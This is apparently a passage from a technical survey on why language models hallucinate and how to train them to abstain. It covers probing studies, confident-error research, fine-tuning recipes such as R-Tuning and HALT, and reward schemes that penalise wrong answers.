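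Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four versions of the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict whether an answer was correct. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best choice is "Hartford", the answer itself. On trivia questions, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85 for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, compared with 0.60 for the average score the model gave to the tokens of its answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer, reached 0.76. So some information about whether the model will answer correctly is available early enough for it to decline.

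In another experiment, which the paper's title refers to, the researchers had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select the answer it rated most likely to be right. On some kinds of question, including those the model usually answered wrongly but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over other ways of choosing. The activations therefore held information about the right answer that the model's usual output did not reflect. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't show how easily training could make the model act on it.

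Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on tasks it had not been trained on, using ten datasets. Most results were above chance, but the probes rarely did better on a new task than a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. This limitation matters less for honesty training, because the coverage problem is mainly about facts. A single cut-off for trivia and film facts looks more plausible than one that also covers mathematics.

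### Errors made with certainty

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a model's activations, how it would behave over repeated attempts at a question. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for cases where the model would guess many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for cases where it would keep giving the same wrong answer. The activations seem to contain a clearer signal of guessing than of consistent error.

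A model can make consistent errors on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put the same questions into two scenarios, one in which a child asks for help with a school project and one in which a student called Bob is taking a hard test where guessing is better than leaving a blank. The model now answered some of them incorrectly. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and how far repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

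Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, setting and measure. Instruction tuning made models more confident in their errors. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was no better than the 9-billion-parameter version. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, for errors of this kind.

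In one test with Llama, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they were not random noise. The experiment does not show how common such errors are in ordinary use, since the researchers chose settings that provoke errors and, in one of them, told the model to guess. But it shows that a model can have the right answer, give a wrong one, and show no sign of doubt on three standard measures.

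Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors in which the model has learnt only a false answer. This can happen when its training text repeats a misconception, as with the battle that every document puts in the wrong year. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "delusion" for a similar error, a false answer that a model gives with unusually high confidence and keeps giving when asked to reconsider. The term covers confident errors from any source, so we cannot tell from it how many come from misconceptions in the training text.

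Common misconceptions may be less of a problem, because the web contains many corrections of popular myths and a model may have learnt both the myth and the correction. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of false beliefs, as long as the models could see the answer options. But if no document corrects a false date, the model has no basis for doubting it.

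### What a threshold cannot remove

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Its internal confidence is above a set threshold for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If it abstains on the rest, it gives 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The error rate among the answers it gives falls from 20% to 7.7%, but it also withholds 80 right answers.

Suppose the trainer wants to remove the remaining 60 errors, but the model is as sure of them as it is of its right answers. Raising the threshold until half of the errors are gone also removes half of the right answers. The model now gives 360 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its error rate is still 7.7%. No threshold can lower this rate, because the signal doesn't distinguish the remaining errors from the right answers.

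Penalising confident errors does not solve this either. If a rater marks the wrong year for the battle as false, the model can learn the correct year, which fixes one fact. It can also become less sure of well-documented dates in general and decline many questions it would have got right. Neither change singles out the other misconceptions that nobody has checked. A rater who shares a misconception will also reward the model for repeating it.

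The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied may be easier to catch. The model answers the same questions correctly in a plain setting, so asking them in several ways could expose a contradiction. If the model has learnt only the false answer, it will probably give that answer however the question is put, and correcting it requires a better source.

### What recent models do

Measurements from 2026 cover larger models than most of the experiments above, but outsiders can usually test only the confidence these models state. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this stated confidence with 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and details a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models chose one of four options and gave a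 probability that its answer was right. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367.

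Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score does not by itself show self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the best score, was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of this may come from recognising the type of question rather than from self-knowledge, since the colour of a kiosk is obviously harder to know than the result of a sum.

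Other tests have found models overconfident. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions, so that the model should abstain. It counted a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8 as unsafe, and a Llama model had the highest unsafe rate, 0.828. Anthropic's models had similar trouble with "none of the above" in 2022.

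Models can also make the opposite mistake, failing to use information they have because of how a question is asked. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding an extra option could make models abstain on problems they were able to solve, even though their middle layers still carried the correct answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as a type of coal when asked directly, but said it did not know when first asked whether it knew the answer.

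*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measures how well models' decisions to abstain match whether their answers were correct. It tested four models, none of which reasoned at length before answering. Each model first answered a question and could then abstain in a second phase. All four abstained more often when their first answer had been wrong, but the difference was sometimes tiny. On one set of short factual questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B abstained after 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, which would leave most of its errors in place. OpenAI's older GPT-4o abstained after 84.6% of its wrong answers, but also after 65.1% of its right ones, so its abstentions would remove most of its right answers along with most of its errors.

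A harder test is to have a model predict its success on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail. This AUROC means that if one problem it settled is paired with one it failed, the settled problem had received the higher probability in about 71% of pairs. In the other 29% or so, a threshold between the two probabilities would have kept the failure and dropped the success.

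## Can a model learn from examples to say "I don't know"?

Goldberg argued that trainers can't make a model honest by giving it examples to copy, because they don't know which facts it has learnt. Researchers have since dealt with this by testing the model first and writing examples that fit the results. On short factual questions like those used in training, this removes many more wrong answers than right ones. But trainers have to write new examples for each model, and long answers need a more complex version of the method.

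### A training set of five questions

The trainer starts with questions that come with correct answers. The model attempts each question several times, and a program compares the attempts with the correct answer. The trainer then sets a threshold. Above it, the training target is the correct answer, and below it the target is "I don't know". Here is an invented example with ten attempts per question and a threshold of 75%:

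| Question | Correct answer | Right attempts | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the genre of Star Wars? | Science fiction | 10 | "Science fiction" |
| On what day was Albert Einstein born? | 14 March 1879 | 9 | "14 March 1879" |
| What is the capital of Connecticut? | Hartford | 8 | "Hartford" |
| What is the name of the film about Han Solo? | Solo | 2 | "I don't know" |
| On what day was a certain retired teacher born? | 3 June 1931 | 0 | "I don't know" |

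Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log p(target | question), much as pretraining did for ordinary text. The model fails on both questions in the last two rows, so it may learn from them to connect "I don't know" with low internal confidence, but it won't learn the film's name or the teacher's birthday. With only five examples it could just as easily memorise the rows, so real training sets are much larger.

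The threshold strongly affects what the model learns. At 15%, the target for the fourth question would be "Solo", and the model would learn to state an answer it gets right one time in five. At 85%, the target for the third question would be "I don't know", and the model would learn to withhold an answer it usually gets right.

This training set needs five checked facts. A program can compare the fifty short answers with an answer key, so nobody has to read them.

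### Three early versions

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning, a widely used form of this training, which first finds the questions a model gets wrong and then fine-tunes it to respond "I don't know" to them. *R-Tuning* (2023) applied this to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, in a single pass through the training data. The method needs a known answer to every training question so that the model's answers can be checked. The trained models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything, and the advantage was greater for larger models.

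The researchers also tested the original model, before R-Tuning, on the questions that the R-Tuning model had chosen to answer. It did well on them too, so the training had probably added few facts and instead taught the model to pick out questions it could already answer.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) contributed a way to score the result by comparing a model's answers before and after training. Its prudence score measures how far the model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Its over-conservativeness score measures how far the model declines questions it could answer before. The two combine into

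honesty score = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Suppose a model declines 70% of the questions it can't answer and 20% of those it can. Its score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75. A model that always declines scores 0.5, and so does one that never declines. This scoring also needs a correct answer for every question, so that a person or program can mark the responses right or wrong. A few responses are hard to mark because the model expresses uncertainty but then gives the right answer. The researchers counted those as "loosely correct".

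Meta automated most of the work for Llama 3, its family of open models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a snippet of text and answered it several times. It then judged how correct and informative the answers were, using the snippet as a reference. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training target.

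With this procedure, the number of training questions no longer depends on how many facts people can check. But Llama 3 grades answers against the snippet, so if the snippet gives the wrong year for a battle, Llama 3 will mark that year as correct. Meta also collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics, where false or contradictory statements are common.

### What happens when a model copies unfamiliar facts

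The recipe replaces correct answers with "I don't know" because Schulman and Goldberg expected that training a model to copy unfamiliar facts would do harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. It used simple questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?"

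To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, making 170 attempts per question. They called a fact "Unknown" if every attempt was wrong, and 36% of the facts were Unknown. In total, the model made more than 15 million attempts at about 90,000 questions.

The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of about 6,000 examples, varying the share of Unknown facts. The target was always the correct answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learnt in pretraining.

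The model learnt Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learnt few of the Unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learnt all of them and was less accurate on the test. The worst case was a model trained only on Unknown facts, whose accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, its accuracy on facts that the original model had always given as its top answer fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

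Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear formula fitted to all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here accuracy is in per cent, and K and U are the known and Unknown facts the model has learnt, each as a share of the training set. The formula predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learnt a training set of only known facts, and 28.6% for one that has learnt a set of only Unknown facts. The researchers also tested types of question absent from training. The effects were less than half as large but had the same signs, so learning unfamiliar locations can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

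The model memorised the new facts, as one reader of Goldberg's essay had expected, but it lost some of its old ones in the process. It gave wrong answers to questions it had once got right, which differs slightly from Schulman's prediction that a model would invent answers it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learnt a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge didn't support.

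Interference between facts could also explain the damage. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers to them become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, long training on unfamiliar facts is a bad idea.

### Replacing the answer with "I don't know"

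Gekhman and colleagues then tried the abstention recipe itself. They took a training set with equal numbers of known and Unknown facts and changed the target for every Unknown fact to "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the outcome for all test questions:

| Target for Unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
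|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the new targets removed about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also removed about 7 right ones. They also protected the model against long training. The other model got worse, while this one's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes, which still left more than a third of those answers wrong.

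Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model only on facts it always got right led to 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts its top answer got right only some of the time. Training on the less certain facts seems to teach the model to use knowledge it has but doesn't reliably draw on. A trainer who made "I don't know" the target answer for all of those facts would lose that benefit.

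The experiment used only one model, because categorising the questions took so much computing. Its questions also had short answers that a program could check by exact match.

### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing Schulman's prediction, because they looked at what a model says when it doesn't know. Their idea is that a model can't find the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. The best it can do is a single guess for all of them:

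P_unf = the P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target for example i, and L is the loss. P is a distribution over responses that does not depend on the question. When training consists of copying answers, the best P matches how often each target occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If those targets are all dates, the model learns to produce a plausible date, and if they are all "I don't know", it learns to say that. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess for unfamiliar questions after training.

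They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, first with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the targets were still spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both of the resulting models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C.

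For trivia questions, they had the model answer each one 12 times and called it unfamiliar if more than six attempts were wrong. They then compared three training sets:

- Every question had its correct answer as the target.
- Familiar questions had their correct answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- The same number of questions had "I don't know", but which ones had nothing to do with familiarity.

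The rest of the training was the same for all three models. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third also said "I don't know", but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones.

Copying careful people has the same weakness, because the gaps in their knowledge only partly overlap with the model's. The more these gaps differ, the more the people's examples resemble the third training set.

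Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same source as their training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the habit of saying "I don't know" carries over to other subjects. They note that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar.

The two experiments use different rules to decide what a model knows. In the invented example, the question about the Han Solo film would be unfamiliar by Kang and colleagues' rule, because the model gets it wrong more than half the time. Gekhman and colleagues would count it as known, because two attempts were right. Neither rule is wrong, but they train models to abstain at different levels of confidence.

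### The InstructGPT objection

Readers of Goldberg's essay had pointed out that InstructGPT hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone, which seemed to contradict the essay. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper behind it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives 21% for InstructGPT. On either figure, the supervised model's rate was less than half of InstructGPT's, though one reader had called its advantage small.

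That reader was right that the chart in the paper pools models of different sizes, which Ouyang and colleagues did because they had limited data. A more serious problem for the objection is that they measured hallucination only on tasks such as summarising a text, where the response should use only information from the input. They counted how often a model added something. In such tasks the person writing the demonstration and the model see the same text, so the gap in knowledge that Schulman worried about hardly arises. Goldberg had explicitly left summaries out of his claim.

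Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, which a model has to answer from memory. The table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative, by model size:

| Model | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| Supervised training only | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
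| InstructGPT | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

Unlike the model in the third row, InstructGPT was also trained on some pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Both models beat the supervised one at every size, though InstructGPT's lead at the smallest size is under two percentage points. So the supervised model looked better when it was given the facts and worse when it had to recall them, roughly as one would expect from Schulman's account.

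TruthfulQA isn't a clean test of that account, however, because a model could do better on popular myths by learning which answers raters dislike, without getting better at recognising its own ignorance. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found causes of hallucination in both stages of training, not only the supervised one. One cause was supervised training on unfamiliar knowledge.

### Why the labels go stale

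A label such as "the model doesn't know this" describes one model at one moment. Reusing such labels to train another model recreates the problem in Schulman's Han Solo example, where a model learns to withhold the name of a film it knows or to make up a title when it doesn't know the film.

Models can differ widely in how often they state facts correctly. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), a paper on long answers, compares four open base models. When all four wrote short biographies, 30.9% of the statements from Llama 3 70B were correct, compared with 12.9% for Llama 3 8B and about 6% each for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. A set of biographical facts that suits the largest model would therefore include many that the others get wrong.

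An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows the danger of training on another model's output, although it concerned reward models, not abstention labels. They built two reward models on Llama 2 7B to judge facts in long answers. They trained one on 10,000 answers from Llama 2 itself and the other on 10,000 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of answers.

GPT-3.5 had stated true facts that Llama 2 didn't know. From these examples, the second reward model learnt to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, whether or not they were true. The researchers then used each reward model in reinforcement learning. In the resulting biographies, 53% of the facts were true with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 64% with the other. For plots of films and books, the shares were 54% and 80%.

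Labels can go out of date even without a new model, because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' worst case, the model ended up getting 44% of the facts it could reliably recall before fine-tuning wrong. If a trainer had labelled those facts as known beforehand, many of the labels would have been wrong afterwards. When a model has access to documents, the label has to describe the model and the page together, because the model may fail a question alone but answer it when given the right page. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets its training targets in this way.

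The trainer can reuse the answer key for each new model but has to redo the labels. The name of the film stays the same whichever model is in training, so people don't need to check it again. Redoing the labels means repeating the testing, which takes computing time. At 170 attempts per question, a set of 6,000 questions needs about a million attempts for each new model.

### Answers that are partly right

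The recipe so far treats each answer as right or wrong, but a biography may contain ten statements of which six are true. Training the model to answer "I don't know" would teach it to withhold those six, while a complete biography written by a human expert may contain facts the model has never learnt.

The HALT method avoids both problems by editing the model's own answer. The researchers show a base model four examples of the task and have it write a response. They split this into fragments, which may be single factual statements, steps in a calculation or lines of code. Llama 3 405B, a much larger model, then checks the fragments against the correct answer or a reference text. The next step depends on how the fragments relate to each other.

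Statements in a biography are mostly independent, so the researchers delete the wrong ones and keep the rest. If nothing is left, the training target becomes "Unsure from here". In a calculation, each step depends on the previous ones, so they cut the response at the first error and end it with "Unsure from here". One of their examples asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills when both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. Suppose the model correctly works out areas of 20 and 40 but then gives the fraction as "20 square units". The target keeps the two areas and ends with "Unsure from here".

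The model generates every statement in the target, so the target should contain nothing the model can't produce. Of the methods in this section, this method comes closest to giving each model the demonstration Schulman wanted for it.

The researchers can make the model more or less cautious by changing which response they edit into the training target. They sample several responses to each prompt, rank them by accuracy, and choose a better or worse one. A less accurate response has fewer statements left after editing, so the model learns to say less. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century Christian saint, the most cautious target contains only the date of his death. The least cautious also includes his approximate year of birth, his sainthood, and his feast day in the Eastern Orthodox Church.

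### What HALT gains and what it needs

The researchers trained one Llama 3 70B model on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming, using cautious settings. On average, 87% of its fragments were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, but its answers were less complete. Completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number that a full answer requires. It averaged 25% according to the results section, while the abstract says the model kept 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning. The two figures agree if completeness after standard fine-tuning is about 47%.

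On those averages, if a full answer takes 20 statements, the HALT model gives about 5 correct ones and fewer than 1 wrong one, while the standard model gives about 9 of each. Which model is better depends on what the user needs and how easily they can spot wrong statements.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each subject and compared the methods by F1 score, which combines correctness C and completeness M as 2CM/(C + M). These are their results for Llama 3 70B, with completeness measured against a full answer:

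| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Abstaining on whole answers | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Random shortening | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT scored higher in all four subjects than the method of either answering in full or abstaining, although that method's results for mathematics and programming varied widely between runs. Random shortening trains the model on answers cut to the same average length as HALT's, regardless of what is true. It did much worse than HALT on biographies, so HALT's advantage there doesn't come from brevity alone. In medicine, where the base model already got most statements right, HALT and random shortening were almost level. HALT was clearly better than standard fine-tuning only on biographies.

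In another version, the model keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain. This preserved about as much of the answer as standard fine-tuning did, and the unmarked part was about as reliable as HALT's usual output. The researchers didn't try it on biographies, because a model could add any number of "uncertain" statements about a person's life.

HALT needs ground truth for every fragment. For biographies, the judge had the person's full Wikipedia article. For the other subjects, it had a worked solution. The researchers used only datasets that included worked solutions, because these made the judge much more accurate. They tested the judge on 1,200 responses whose fragments they had labelled by hand. It made about 0.3 errors per biography of roughly ten statements, but more than one error per eight lines of code.

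The labels also depend on what the reference text includes. The judge checks whether a statement is true according to the Wikipedia article, so it may reject a true statement that the article leaves out. Each model writes its own fragments, so the judge has to label a new set for every new model. Finally, the method can't train on a person for whom the researchers have no reference text.

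## What reward makes admitting ignorance the best policy?

Schulman planned to use rewards to teach a model when to abstain. "I don't know" would score below a right answer and above a wrong one, and the exact scores would determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it maximizes its score by answering whenever p is above zero. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the possible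 answers. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in Nature in April, examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but may still score it below an answer with factual errors. These benchmarks don't train a model directly, but developers look at the scores when they choose data, training methods and which model to release.

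On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The company's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong ones.

### The penalty sets the threshold

Suppose the trainer gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model that answers with a chance p of being right earns on average

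p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A trainer who wants a particular threshold can turn the formula round and set L = t/(1 − t). The table gives three cases, with the average score for answering at different chances of being right:

| Threshold | Penalty L | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
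|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the middle case, which contradicts its own formula, because a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds. The Nature version gives a penalty of 3.

The trainer can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. With 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is again t. All that matters is where the score for abstaining lies between the other two. If a right answer scores R, abstaining A and a wrong answer W, then

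threshold = (A − W)/(R − W)

Ordinary marking has A = W, so its threshold is zero.

The formula gives the best policy, but the model still has to learn it, which requires some internal signal of p. If the penalty is harsh, a weak model may learn to abstain on everything.

### Training with a penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored a correct answer 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under these scores, answering is better than admitting ignorance only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with known answers. An automatic grader, called a verifier, marked whether each response was correct.

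The training algorithm has the model respond to each question several times, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model responds eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is (2 − 5)/8, or about −0.4. The abstention scores 0, which is above average, so training encourages it along with the right answers. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average would be about 0.4, and training would discourage the abstention.

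The model's own attempts thus sort the questions into known and unknown, and they keep doing so as the model changes.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave −1 to abstentions as well as to wrong answers. They also tried supervised training on the correct answers, and a version of R-Tuning that used "I don't know" as the target for any question the model had failed 256 times out of 256. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and declined questions for the Llama model on CRAG, both with retrieved documents to consult and from memory alone:

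| Training | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 |
| Copying correct answers | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0 | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |

The paper's abstract highlights a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, but this compares TruthRL with a model that had no extra training. Comparing TruthRL with the binary reward is fairer, because the two methods differ only in how they score an abstention. When the models were given documents, scoring abstentions TruthRL's way halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by 3.7 percentage points.

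When the model answered from memory, the binary reward did harm. The model stopped declining questions altogether, which raised its right answers by 2.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 12.7. One would expect this from a reward that makes any guess better than none. The loss of right answers under TruthRL also varied between models. Without documents, the Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

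Wei and colleagues also looked at a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, again using the Llama model with documents. The TruthRL model declined 84.5% of them and answered the rest incorrectly. The model with the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

In another experiment, they changed the score for abstaining. By the formula above, scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model behaved accordingly:

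| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score. But they define that score as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty were 3, the model in the last row would score 3.1 points per hundred questions, compared with −1.6 for the model in the middle row. The experiment confirms that the reward moves the threshold, but it doesn't show which threshold a developer should choose.

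Giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions it had failed 256 times before training lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7. The paper suggests that these labels went out of date as training changed which questions the model could answer, which can also happen in supervised training.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A single threshold can't suit every use. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry might kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a wrong answer might lose 3 points, a right one earn 1 and "I don't know" earn 0. Some human exams also have stated penalties, including the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

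When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model does best on some tests and a bold one on others, and developers can argue about which test is fair. Stating the penalty in the question lets one model do best on all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. The 2025 preprint calls this behavioural calibration. A behaviourally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold given in the instructions and abstains when it is below, whatever the threshold. The preprint's definition reverses this comparison, but its proposed instruction makes the meaning clear. An auditor can test for behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

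Current models partly behave this way. When the instructions made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty, the share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions, so its low score under ordinary marking was partly due to declining to guess.

The Nature paper also tests four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

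Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In the method they chose, the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. With a stated penalty of 0, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.51, although here they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The other three models followed the same pattern.

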